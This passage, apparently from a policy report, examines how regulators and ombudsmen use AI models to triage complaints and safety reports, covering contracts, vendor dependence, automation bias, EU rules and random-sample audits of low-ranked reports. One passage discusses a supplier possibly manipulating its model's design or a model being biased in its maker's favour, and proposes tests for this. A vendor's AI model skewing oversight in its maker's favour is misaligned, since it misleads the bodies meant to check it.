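In 2020 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) expected a very large number of reports about COVID-19 vaccines. On 14 September it awarded Genpact, a technology services company, a £1.5 million contract for an AI tool. In the award notice, *SafetyConnect* (2020), the agency said that it could not adapt its old systems to the volume and that its planned competitive purchase would finish too late. It warned that without the tool, slow detection of safety problems would directly threaten patients' lives. The agency received one tender, and the notice lists price as the only criterion.

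The tool was in use by December 2020, three months after the award. It turned the free text of reports into structured data, which staff reviewed and corrected, according to MHRA's *Freedom of Information request on Contract Award Notice 2020 / S207-506291* (2022). MHRA says in its *Freedom of Information request on the yellow card reports* (2022) that the tool reduced the manual coding of each report. The agency did not use the tool to assess reports, so this was not triage, but the codes affected which counts included a report.

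The MHRA probably could not run the tool itself. Its contract listing (MHRA, 2021) includes a subscription agreement and an order for software as a service, which the supplier normally operates. The agency published both with redactions. When asked for its methodology, it replied that it had not published any but hoped to write a paper (MHRA, *FOI 23/269*, 2023). Outsiders therefore could not check how often the tool miscoded reactions during the country's largest vaccination campaign.

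The listed contract ended in September 2022, but the MHRA was still describing the tool in the present tense in May 2023, so it may have extended the arrangement. The MHRA's competitive purchase had drawn ten tenders, and quality counted for 70% of the decision. MHRA's *SafetyConnect* (2021) lists the Danish company Insife as the winner of that £4.9 million contract in May 2021. A new database was due to go live on 28 May 2024, according to MHRA's *Send and receive information on adverse drug reactions (ADRs)*. It is unclear whether Genpact's tool is still in use.

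The emergency purchase was defensible, because waiting for the competitive tender would have left the MHRA coding reports with systems it considered inadequate during the first months of vaccination. But the MHRA had little bargaining power, because there was only one bidder and it could not move the deadline.

### Elsa and the ban on Claude

Elsa originally ran on Claude, Anthropic's model. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company and the Pentagon disagreed over their use in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. His post allowed a six-month phase-out, but the FDA's parent department, HHS, warned staff the same day and cut off their direct access to Claude the following Monday. An FDA employee could still reach Claude through Elsa at first, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*,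 but a notice on an internal website said that Google's Gemini would become Elsa's main model. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* reports that HHS also kept ChatGPT available.

One anonymous FDA employee told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and predicted that switching its AI tool, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, explain why this might be right. The consulting firm Deloitte had built Elsa with its own document search and prompts, tuned to Claude, so the FDA would have to re-engineer and revalidate the whole system. Chew and Yang, who advise companies that deal with the FDA, offer no measurements of Elsa before and after the switch.

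In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the government-wide ban unlawful (FedScoop, 2026, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). But in September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It is unclear whether the FDA has gone back to Claude.

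Elsa is a general assistant, although Chew and Yang write that reviewers also use it to set regulatory priorities. A forced switch to another model would be more disruptive for a triage system with a fixed cut-off. If staff read every report that Claude scores at 70 or more out of 100, switching to Gemini with the same cut-off might double or halve the number of reports they read. They would have to choose a new cut-off, and would need reports with known outcomes to do it well.

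### One model, many oversight bodies

Suppose a device regulator, a hospital safety system and an ombudsman all receive reports about a faulty infusion pump. Each uses a different model, and each model has a 20% chance of ranking such reports too low. If the models err independently, the chance that all three bodies miss the pump is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three use the same model and it makes the same mistake at each body, the chance is 20%.

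Oversight bodies' triage errors probably overlap in part, whether or not the bodies use the same model. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and so share some errors, while bodies that use the same model receive differently worded reports, which can lead to different errors. But agreement between bodies is weaker evidence when they share a model. The OECD's incident monitor filters news with OpenAI's models, and the experimental tool for classifying the AI Incident Database uses Claude. If both relied on the same model, a harm missing from both could be mistaken for one that had not happened.

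Supervised firms may also use the same software as their regulator. According to the FDA, ENNOV makes its software for both regulators and drug companies. A company and the agency could then make the same coding mistake, so that neither notices it. The company could also test how the software codes a report before sending it.

Sharing a model has advantages too. If one body finds that the model ignores a certain kind of report, it can warn the others, and a supplier with 30 customers has more chances to discover a fault than a supplier with one. This works only if contracts allow customers to discuss the faults they find.

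### Sorting reports about the supplier

An oversight body that receives reports about AI companies may use one of those companies' models to sort the reports. The OECD monitor already does this, since its filter uses an OpenAI model and screens events that involve ChatGPT. There is no evidence that OpenAI's models favour OpenAI, but outsiders can't check without an error rate.

State governments could face the same conflict. California makes laws for AI companies, and its governor has formed a partnership with Anthropic to bring AI into state government (Chakraborty, 2026, *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI*). The partnership is not evidence that any agency uses Claude to sort reports about Anthropic.

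Deliberate tampering is probably the least likely problem, because a supplier caught doing it could lose its government customers. Judges disagreed about this risk in the two court rulings. In the Pentagon case, the majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". Lin found the government's conduct inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, partly because the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's newest model in sensitive work.

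Accidental bias is easier to imagine than deliberate bias. A model trained on its maker's help pages might treat a complaint about the product as a user's mistake. An oversight body can test for this by comparing the model's scores for two copies of each report that differ only in the name of the AI company. It could also sort reports about one company with another company's model, though a competitor has an interest in making those reports look more serious.

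Sending reports to a vendor's model also raises a confidentiality problem. NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'* quotes an FDA reviewer as saying that the agency did not want Anthropic's engineers to see its files. A whistleblower at an AI company would have a stronger objection if their account of its misconduct passed through that company's servers. The contract can forbid the supplier to keep or read the reports, but the whistleblower has to trust the supplier to comply. Running an openly available model on the oversight body's own computers would avoid the problem. Califf, the former FDA commissioner, also warned NOTUS of conflicts of interest when the health department works with technology companies. A regulator may hesitate to fine a company whose software it relies on to process reports.

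### Building in-house

The usual defence of relying on vendors is that oversight bodies can't build such systems themselves, or can't do so quickly or cheaply enough. The MHRA's experience supports this, since it had an outside tool working in three months while its planned replacement took years. An agency would also struggle to develop a language model as good as the commercial ones.

An oversight body can control a model without having created it. The FDA built its own model for rating drug-quality alerts, and the Toronto researchers adapted an openly available version of Llama to rank hospital incidents. A body that holds a copy of such a model can run it unchanged for years, examine it and test it without asking permission. It still needs computers and people who can maintain the model. If the only two engineers who understand it resign, an in-house system can be as hard to change as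 a vendor's. In-house work is more realistic for a narrow task such as ranking than for a database that takes in 6 million reports a year.

### Terms to put in the contract

A body that buys its system can reduce its dependence on the supplier through a contract that prevents silent updates. The supplier could agree to freeze each version for a year and give 90 days' notice of a replacement. The ombudsman in the earlier example would then run both versions on the same month of complaints and read those that had dropped out of the top 200, including the five about funeral plans. Replay tests on old reports would add another check. A version can't stay frozen indefinitely, because it lacks recent knowledge and suppliers eventually retire old models.

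An oversight body can use logs to explain old decisions. For each report, it should store the text as it arrived, the model version, the instructions, the score, the cut-off and whether anyone read the report. At 10 kilobytes of text per report, 6 million reports a year take up 60 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. The body should keep the logs on its own systems, since it may need them most in a dispute with the supplier.

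Audit rights should let the oversight body and an outside auditor submit test reports in bulk, see what information affects the scores and publish error rates. These rights must also bind subcontractors, because in a system like AEMS, auditing the main contractor would achieve little if the company whose AI codes the reports could refuse to be audited.

The contract should also entitle the body to export its data in a format that other suppliers can read. Drug-safety agencies have an international standard, E2B(R3), for exchanging reports. The body should also ask for its staff's corrections and decisions, because a new supplier would need them to train or test a replacement.

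In a yearly exit rehearsal, staff would sort a week's reports without the supplier's system to test whether the body could leave the supplier. For the ombudsman, that means about 250 complaints, or 12.5 hours of work at three minutes each. The exercise also keeps staff in practice at manual sorting, and comparing their choices with the model's may reveal mistakes by either. It should assume very short notice, since HHS staff had only a weekend between the warning and losing Claude. No contract term would have protected them, because the order came from their own government.

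Small bodies have little power to demand such terms, although several could negotiate together. But they can leave a vendor more easily than large bodies can, because they have fewer complaints to sort by hand. The Bank of Ghana received about 2,400 complaints a year, which its staff could sort in 120 hours at three minutes each.

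## Whether human review corrects the ranking

Oversight bodies that use AI triage usually say that a person makes the final decision. HHS, for example, describes the FDA's risk tool for drug-quality alerts as having a "Human-in-the-Loop". That may be true of every report staff open, but it does not cover the reports they never open.

In the example of 1,000 reports a month, careful staff can dismiss the 160 unimportant reports above the cut-off, but they cannot rescue the ten important ones below it. Let *R* be the model's recall and *d* the share of important reports that staff recognise when they read them. The recall of the whole process is then

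R × d.

If *R* is 80% and *d* is 90%, the body acts on 36 of the 50 important reports, or 72%. Since *d* cannot exceed 100%, reading the top of the list can improve precision but not recall, except indirectly, when a report prompts staff to search for others like it. In practice, this review protects firms from unfounded inquiries better than it protects people whose reports rank low.

### A hotline that displayed wrong scores

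The best evidence on how staff treat a priority score comes from child protection. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether social workers should investigate suspected child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely someone is to call about the child again. It converts the estimates to a scale of 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score among the children concerned. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool flags the call as a "mandatory" investigation, which the worker can decline only with a supervisor's approval.

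The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so some calls had shown the wrong score, though the errors were usually small. This gave the researchers a natural experiment that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. They recalculated the score each call should have had and compared it with what the workers did up to December 2017. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, calls about families already under investigation and calls without a score, leaving 11,802 cases.

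| Calls | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All calls, both before and after the tool arrived | about 45% |
| Calls that deserved a flag, before the tool | 58% |
| Calls that deserved a flag, after the tool | 71% |
| Calls that displayed a flag | 66% |
| Calls that displayed a flag by mistake | 57% |
| Calls displaying 11 to 15, where the true score was higher | almost 60% |
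| Other calls displaying 11 to 15 | about 30% |

The tool influenced which calls the workers investigated. They investigated the same share of calls as before, probably because the county investigates as many as it can, but they chose more of the calls that scored high. However, when the displayed score was too low, they investigated about twice as often as they did for other calls displaying similar scores. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated calls that should have been flagged about as often as calls that displayed a flag.

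The reviewers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, an inflated score had little effect on their decisions, but they still investigated 57% of the calls the tool had flagged by mistake.

Social workers' findings on their visits suggest that the call workers were responding to real risk. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, more than half of the investigations led to services for the family, compared with 15% for other calls in that range.

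The study compares workers' decisions with the model's corrected scores, not with what happened to the children. Some corrected scores used information that changed as the case developed, such as who the suspected abuser was. If an investigation produced that information, the corrected score would match the decision to investigate partly because of that decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such updates mattered less than the fault itself. As with any selective labels, nobody knows how many children were at risk in the calls that workers declined.

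### From a hotline to a regulator

The most important difference is that hotline workers handle every call, whatever its score, so they could correct low scores. The study is therefore good evidence about a tool that reorders a queue or gives advice, but it provides almost no support for relying on human review when a cut-off determines which cases reviewers see.

The workers also had information that the model lacked. They knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which held the correct values for the inputs that the tool had turned into zeros. A reviewer at a regulator often has only the text that the model scored, so an omission by the manufacturer distorts both the score and the reviewer's judgment.

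A broken database query is also easier to notice than a blind spot that reviewers share with the model. The screeners in the invented hospital, for example, would see nothing wrong with the model's low scores for late doses.

Workload also affects whether human review corrects the ranking. Allegheny County's hotlines record about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). That is about 41 a day for the whole county, while Indonesia's financial regulator has about 40 requests and complaints a day per staff member.

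Whether people correct scores upward or downward probably depends on which mistake they fear. A call worker who ignores a child in danger may later learn that the child died. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland, where clerical errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. A complaints officer who closes a valid complaint about a $40 fee will seldom hear of it again, so complaints officers may be less alert to low scores than the call workers were.

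Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on people who review complaints, safety reports or alerts with the help of a language model. CIOMS notes that the drug safety field has little experience testing people and AI as a team. The closest recent evidence is from academic peer review. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared ratings of conference papers by people, by people whose reviews showed signs of AI help, and by language models alone. The models rated good and bad papers too similarly. Reviewers with AI help separated them more sharply than the models did, but less sharply than other human reviewers. The reviewers chose whether to use AI, so those who did may already have been less careful.

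### Agreeing too easily and overriding too often

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A cut-off produces errors of omission even if the staff have no automation bias.

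*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot to attend to. It adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a complaint in full and one minute to read an AI summary and approve the suggested outcome. With 40 complaints a day, they can read all of them in under seven hours. With 80, they can read at most 44 in full in an eight-hour day. They must approve the other 36 from the summary, although the body can still truthfully state that a person decided all 80.

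A more accurate model can make human review worse, because reviewers are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. CIOMS suggests that high-performing systems may need special monitoring because of this low-prevalence effect. If a model's advice to close a case is wrong once in 100 times, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99% of the time. Over 800 such cases in a month, a perfect reviewer would overrule the model about eight times, while the reviewer who approves everything would never do so. A manager who sees only their agreement rates with the model, 99% and 100%, will hardly notice the difference.

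Staff can also lose the skill they need to review well. The Allegheny workers had made these decisions without a score before 2016, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. CIOMS expects AI to free drug-safety staff for more demanding work, but warns that it may also leave the workforce smaller and less experienced. Assessors learn to recognise an odd report by reading hundreds of ordinary ones, and AI takes over the ordinary ones first.

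The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using automation. Triage for rare harms produces so many false alarms, as in the liver-failure example, that many staff would stop taking the flag seriously after a few weeks. In experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people relied less on an algorithm when they saw it repeat a mistake, and giving them some control over its output reduced the aversion.

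Overriding a correct score isn't always a mistake. Allegheny's workers declined about a third of the calls that displayed a flag, and some of those families may have been investigated recently. The score measures only risk, while the workers also had to consider resources and what the caller had said. But overrides can also introduce bias. In a study of bail in Kentucky that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention. The Allegheny data showed no comparable difference. An oversight body could run the same check by comparing how often its staff overrule the model on reports from patients and from doctors, or on complaints about different banks.

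### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act places strict duties on high-risk AI systems, such as record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical aid, or sorts emergency patients (Springlex, 2024). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026, explain how to read the list.

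Under the European Commission's draft, the intended use alone determines whether a system falls under an entry, and a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring human involvement. One example in the Commission's *Essential Services* is software that listens to waiting emergency calls and alerts the call-taker to any that sound life-threatening. It is high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do.

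Annex III does not mention complaint triage by name. The list is exhaustive, so a use that matches no entry is not high-risk under it. The table applies the draft to several kinds of sorting.

| What the AI does | Status under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls by urgency | High-risk |
| Ranks applications for unemployment support | High-risk |
| Helps examine asylum applications and complaints about them | Covered by an entry |
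| Handles complaints about loan decisions, without scoring credit | Outside the credit-scoring entry |
| Sorts court claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Covered by an entry but exempt |
| Recommends whether a court should admit a claim | High-risk |
| Ranks reports of side effects, device faults or AI incidents | No matching entry |

The last row is an inference from the list, as the Commission gives no such example. CIOMS advises drug-safety organisations to assess each system case by case, with legal advice where needed. An ombudsman is a harder case, because Annex III also covers AI that helps alternative dispute resolution bodies interpret facts and law. A tool that only sends pension complaints to the pensions team would probably be exempt, but one that judges which complaints are likely to succeed might well not be.

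Under the draft's exemptions, a system for visa files can count as a "narrow procedural task" if it files documents into fixed folders, but not if it ranks them by value, filters them out or hides them. The Commission reasons that scoring and ranking influence the later human assessment. The same reasoning fits a tool that hides 800 of 1,000 complaints, but that reasoning has no effect unless the tool falls under one of the entries.

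The EU AI Act's duties for Annex III systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Once the duties apply, Article 14 will require that the people overseeing a high-risk system can override it and are aware of automation bias, but neither requirement helps with a report that they never see.

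The US Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memo M-25-21 sets minimum practices, including human oversight, for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. For a report below the review cut-off, the priority score is the only basis for leaving it unreviewed, but an agency could argue that a score is never a principal basis because a reviewer makes the decision. Before the memo, HHS had put its two drug-quality tools outside the comparable categories that then applied.

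The CIOMS Working Group XIV report, published on 4 December 2025, has no legal force, but it covers drug-safety triage directly. Under its guidance, some human oversight is always necessary, and an organisation needs a risk assessment to justify leaving people out of any major or supporting process. CIOMS distinguishes a "human-in-the-loop", who can intervene in every decision, from a "human-on-the-loop", who helps to design the system and monitors how it runs. If staff review only the reports ranked above a cut-off, only human-on-the-loop oversight can cover those below it. CIOMS also accepts that human review alone does not guarantee accurate results, and suggests checking a sample or all of a system's outputs against the expected results. A body that did this for low scores as well as high ones would go further than the AI Act requires of most complaint triage.

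### Making review more than a formality

The simplest improvement is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the score. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this order reduces over-reliance on AI recommendations. That evidence comes from other kinds of AI-assisted decision, but the method takes little time to try. If it adds two minutes per report, a team that reads 200 reports a month would spend less than seven extra hours a month on it.

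The order of the queue can reveal the AI's score, so the software has to shuffle the reports. It can shuffle them within each day's batch of about ten, so that an urgent report waits a few hours at most. It should also hide the AI's summary and recommendation until the reviewer has entered a grade. The model will not have influenced that first grade, which makes it a useful label for retraining. CIOMS similarly recommends that the people who label test data should preferably not know about the specific model under test.

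A body must also decide what to do when the reviewer and the score disagree. In the example, only 40 of the 200 reports deserve attention, so good reviewers would disagree with the model about the other 160. Sending every disagreement to a second reader would nearly double the work, while sending only disagreements about the 20 highest-scoring reports would add at most 20 readings.

Oversight bodies can also require reviewers to give written reasons, but the effect depends on which decisions need them. In Allegheny, workers needed approval to decline a flagged call, so agreeing with the tool was easier than overruling it. That may suit a child-welfare hotline, where a child may die if a case is missed. If a complaints body asks for reasons only when staff overrule the model, the easiest choice is to accept the model's recommendation to close a case, even when it is wrong. Asking for a reason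 at every closure means that closing a case is no longer easier. One sentence is enough if it cites a fact from the report, such as "the bank's letter shows it refunded the fee on 3 May". De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions. Supervisors would need to spot-check the reasons, since a hurried reviewer could ask a language model to write them.

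*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations from the model can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Highlighting the sentence "patient expired" in a long device report makes checking easy, because a reviewer can do it in seconds, but a paragraph arguing that a death was probably unrelated to the device does not. Allegheny's tool gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have exposed the zeros, or might have persuaded workers that they need not open the records.

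Reviewers also need enough time and independence to disagree with the ranking. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch* (2026), a simulation of hospital triage by several AI agents, raises the possibility that a review stage with neither leaves bias unchanged and creates a false sense of safety. The simulation used only language models, but the concern also applies to a person who has to review 80 complaints a day.

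None of these measures lets a reviewer correct the ranking of a report that ranks too low. To allow that, the body has to mix some low-ranked reports into the queue, unmarked. Each month it could replace the 20 lowest-ranked of the 200 reports with 20 drawn at random from the 800 below the cut-off. Ten of those 800 deserve attention, so the random draws would turn up one important report about every four months, and the body would probably miss more than that among the 20 it gave up. This is an inefficient way to find missed harms, but reviewers could no longer assume that every report in the queue scored high. The body could also use the results to estimate how many important reports fall below the cut-off, as the next section explains.

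Reviewers may skim the mixed-in reports if they can recognise them. Those reports therefore need the same layout and kind of AI summary as the others, and they should come from the same day's arrivals, since a three-week-old complaint would be easy to spot in a batch of new ones.

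## Audits that sample the reports ranked low

Staff can estimate how many important reports the model ranks too low by drawing enough low-ranked reports at random and examining each one fully. Other audit designs don't measure this directly, because they depend on harms someone already knows about.

### How the audit works

The body that receives 1,000 reports a month and reads the top 200 has 9,600 reports fall below its cut-off over a year. Each month a random number generator picks 100 of that month's 800 low-ranked reports, and staff examine them as they would any report from the top of the list, including any phone calls. The software mixes them with other reports and hides the scores. Suppose that after a year staff have judged 15 of the 1,200 sampled reports (1.25%) to deserve attention.

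Lawyers use the same method when they search large document collections for a lawsuit. Software ranks the documents, the lawyers stop reading at some point, and they then sample what they left unread. They call the share of relevant documents in the unread pile "elusion", as Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain. If *F* is the number of important reports found above the cut-off, *N* the number below it and *e* the elusion, then

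recall = F / (F + eN).

Even an elusion of 1.25% means that about 120 of the 9,600 low-ranked reports deserved attention. Staff found 480 above the cut-off, so recall is 480 / 600, or 80%. Because the sample contained only 15 such reports, the true elusion could plausibly be anywhere from 0.70% to 2.05%, which would mean 67 to 197 missed reports and a recall of 88% to 71%.

Staff should draw the sample from everything the body received, including complaints that a chatbot answered or a duplicate finder merged, and not only from the reports the model ranked. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises consultants in legal document review who would test the software but not keyword filters or manual review.

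The audit must use the body's normal standard for judging severity. If a committee decides what counts as severe, there must be a way to refer the sampled reports to it. Specialists can read all of them and refer only the doubtful ones, but the estimate will then omit any severe reports the specialists dismiss.

The body should also fix the sample size in advance. Lawyers often draw a sample of relevant documents first, then review the collection in batches until they have found a target share of that sample. Lewis and colleagues prove that this stops too early on average. With a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, the lawyers stop when they find the fifth, but by then they have typically found only about 45% of the relevant documents in the collection. An oversight body would make the same mistake if it adjusted its model and repeated the audit until the result looked good,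 because each repeat is another chance to pass by luck. If an inadequate model has a 20% chance of passing one audit by luck, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent audits.

Courts have penalised parties that missed their stated targets, and Lewis and colleagues cite a 2018 airline antitrust case as an example. An oversight body has no opponent checking the reports it leaves unread, so it would have to hold itself to its targets.

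### What an empty sample proves

A sample may contain no serious reports. If the true share of serious reports is *r*, the probability that 3,000 random reports include none is (1 − *r*)^3000. This falls to 5% when *r* is 0.0998%, so staff who find none can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of reports read gives approximately the same limit.

In the Toronto hospital study, specialists found 1,037 severe reports through manual screening and did not escalate 98,564 reports. If 0.1% of the unescalated reports were severe, the screening would have missed almost 100. The table shows what samples of different sizes from the unescalated reports would establish about the screening if they contained no severe reports. It assumes that reviewing each report takes ten minutes.

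| Reports sampled, none severe | Reading time | Highest plausible severe share | Severe reports that could remain | Lowest plausible recall of the screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 385 | 64 hours | 0.78% | 764 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 167 hours | 0.30% | 295 | 78% |
| 2,400 | 400 hours | 0.12% | 123 | 89% |
| 3,000 | 500 hours | 0.10% | 98 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 1,667 hours | 0.03% | 30 | 97% |

Two of these sizes are common in legal work. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* calls a "margin of error of ±5%" at 95% confidence an obscure way of describing a random sample of 385, and says ±2% means 2,400. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on the number 2,399, which comes from the same calculation. A margin of error stated this way is little use when serious reports are scarce. Taken literally, a margin of ±2 percentage points around a 0.5%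 rate would allow up to 2,464 severe reports in Toronto. The real range is much narrower at low rates, so a body should publish the number of reports read, the number of serious ones found and the resulting range for recall.

A sample with no severe reports may also be unlikely. At the rate of about 0.26% that Hope and colleagues' English and Welsh reports suggested, a sample of 3,000 in Toronto would contain about eight severe reports, and the old screening's recall would be between 67% and 90%. Even that wide a range would be far more informative than the 100% the study had to assume.

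### Reading more where misses are likely

Staff can sample some low-ranked reports more heavily than others, as long as they record each report's chance of selection and correct for it afterwards. They can do this for reports just below the cut-off, which are the most likely near misses, for small categories, which a simple random sample may barely include, and for reports that resemble nothing on file, which may describe a new harm.

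In this example, staff again read 1,200 of the 9,600 reports.

| Low-ranked reports | Received | Read | Important ones found | Each stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 2,400 | 600 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| Small categories and odd reports | 800 | 200 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| All others | 6,400 | 400 | 2 | 16 | 32 |
| Total | 9,600 | 1,200 | 24 | | 120 |

Staff read one in four of the reports near the cut-off, so each important report they find there counts as four. If *p* is a report's chance of selection, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the number of missed reports is the sum of the weights 1/*p* over the important reports in the sample. Staff find 24 important reports among the 1,200 they read. Without the weights, they would conclude that 2% of all low-ranked reports were important and estimate 192 missed reports, when the true number is 120.

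The weighted design finds important reports with far less reading than simple random sampling, which would take 1,920 readings to find 24. It is only slightly better for measuring recall, with a typical error of about 27 missed reports compared with 29. Each of the two important reports found in the largest group counts as 16, so finding one more or one fewer would change the estimated total by 16. A body that wants a precise recall figure should not cut its reading of that group too far.

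As with the correction for police patrols, weighting works only if every report has some chance of selection. Staff can still pick reports on a hunch, but the calculation must exclude those picks.

### A police force that investigated cases it would have closed

The closest example of such an audit on a live triage tool comes from Kent Police in England, who have used a statistical tool on minor assaults and public order offences since January 2018. *The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)* (McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. After a preliminary investigation, control-room staff answer eight questions, such as whether there is a named suspect and whether the victim supports a prosecution, and a formula estimates the chance of solving the case. The tool then advises the force to investigate further, close the case or, if the victim seems vulnerable or the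 suspect has a record, refer it to a supervisor. The force applied the tool 7,947 times in the first six months.

Police seldom solve a case after closing it, so they rarely learn when the tool was wrong to advise closing one (the selective labels problem). To find these mistakes, the force fully investigated 788 randomly selected cases, whatever the tool advised. McFadzien and Sherman (2021) report the results in *Hold them or fold them*.

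| Tool's advice | Cases investigated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 360 | 19 | 5.3% |
| Screen out | 428 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Total | 788 | 22 | 2.8% |

The 0.7% elusion is a strong reason to close the 428, which were more than half of the work. But they included three of the 22 solvable cases, so recall was 86%, and with so few solvable cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 97%.

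McFadzien and Sherman call the result an improvement on the original tests three years earlier, in which the tool had a false-negative figure of 3%. That figure was most likely also the share of screened-out cases that proved solvable. This share falls when fewer cases are solvable, and police had solved about 13% of all cases in the earlier test sample, compared with 2.8% in the random check. If the tool set aside 69% of the earlier sample and 3% of those were solvable, it missed about 16% of solvable cases then and 14% later. The difference is far too small to count as progress with numbers like these.

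The audit measured only whether police can solve a case, which is what the tool predicts. It could not show whether the closed cases included people in danger. An oversight body that trains its model to predict whether a report will lead to an inquiry, and audits for the same outcome, would have the same gap.

### What random tax audits revealed

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has far more experience with random checks. Most of its audits target returns that look suspicious, but it also audits a random sample almost line by line for research. The random audits for tax year 2014 made up about 2% of all audits.

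*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used the random audits to examine how the IRS chooses its targets. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The gap was largest among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

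Because of selective labels, ordinary audits could show the gap but not whether it was justified. The 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014 supplied the missing information. Elzayn and colleagues used the credit's claimants in that sample, whose errors they knew, as a test population and simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of them, the credit's actual audit rate.

| How the returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
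|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest wrongly claimed credits, if known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest underpaid tax, if known | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest underpaid tax, as a model predicts it | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The gap reverses when audits aim to find the largest underpayments. The IRS mainly looked for wrongly claimed credits, often for a child who did not qualify, and those errors were more common on Black claimants' returns. The largest underpayments came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Prediction errors probably added to the gap, since the actual disparity was larger than it would have been if the IRS had known exactly which credits were wrongly claimed.

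The random audits exposed this because examiners looked for every kind of error, not just the wrongly claimed credits that the IRS model predicted. A score that measured only how well the model found those credits would not have revealed it. Reviewers at an oversight body should likewise judge sampled reports against the body's whole remit. If a model predicts which complaints end in a refund, the reviewers should also look for other harms, such as a customer losing their flat.

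The study does not settle what the IRS should do, because its race estimates are imperfect and auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues still find that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost.

### Combining random and targeted review

An oversight body might hope to get its estimate from the reports it reads anyway. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, including IRS researchers, tested this approach in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), using random tax audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year, a program chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000, received the audit results a year later, and estimated the average underpayment across the pool.

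The simplest method picked the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. Another picked 10% at random and the rest by prediction. The team's method, adaptive bin sampling, sorts returns into groups with similar predictions and draws more often from the riskier groups. Every return in a group has the same chance of selection. Because these chances are known, the program can apply the weights described above.

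| Method | Underpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Typical spread around it | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from a model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
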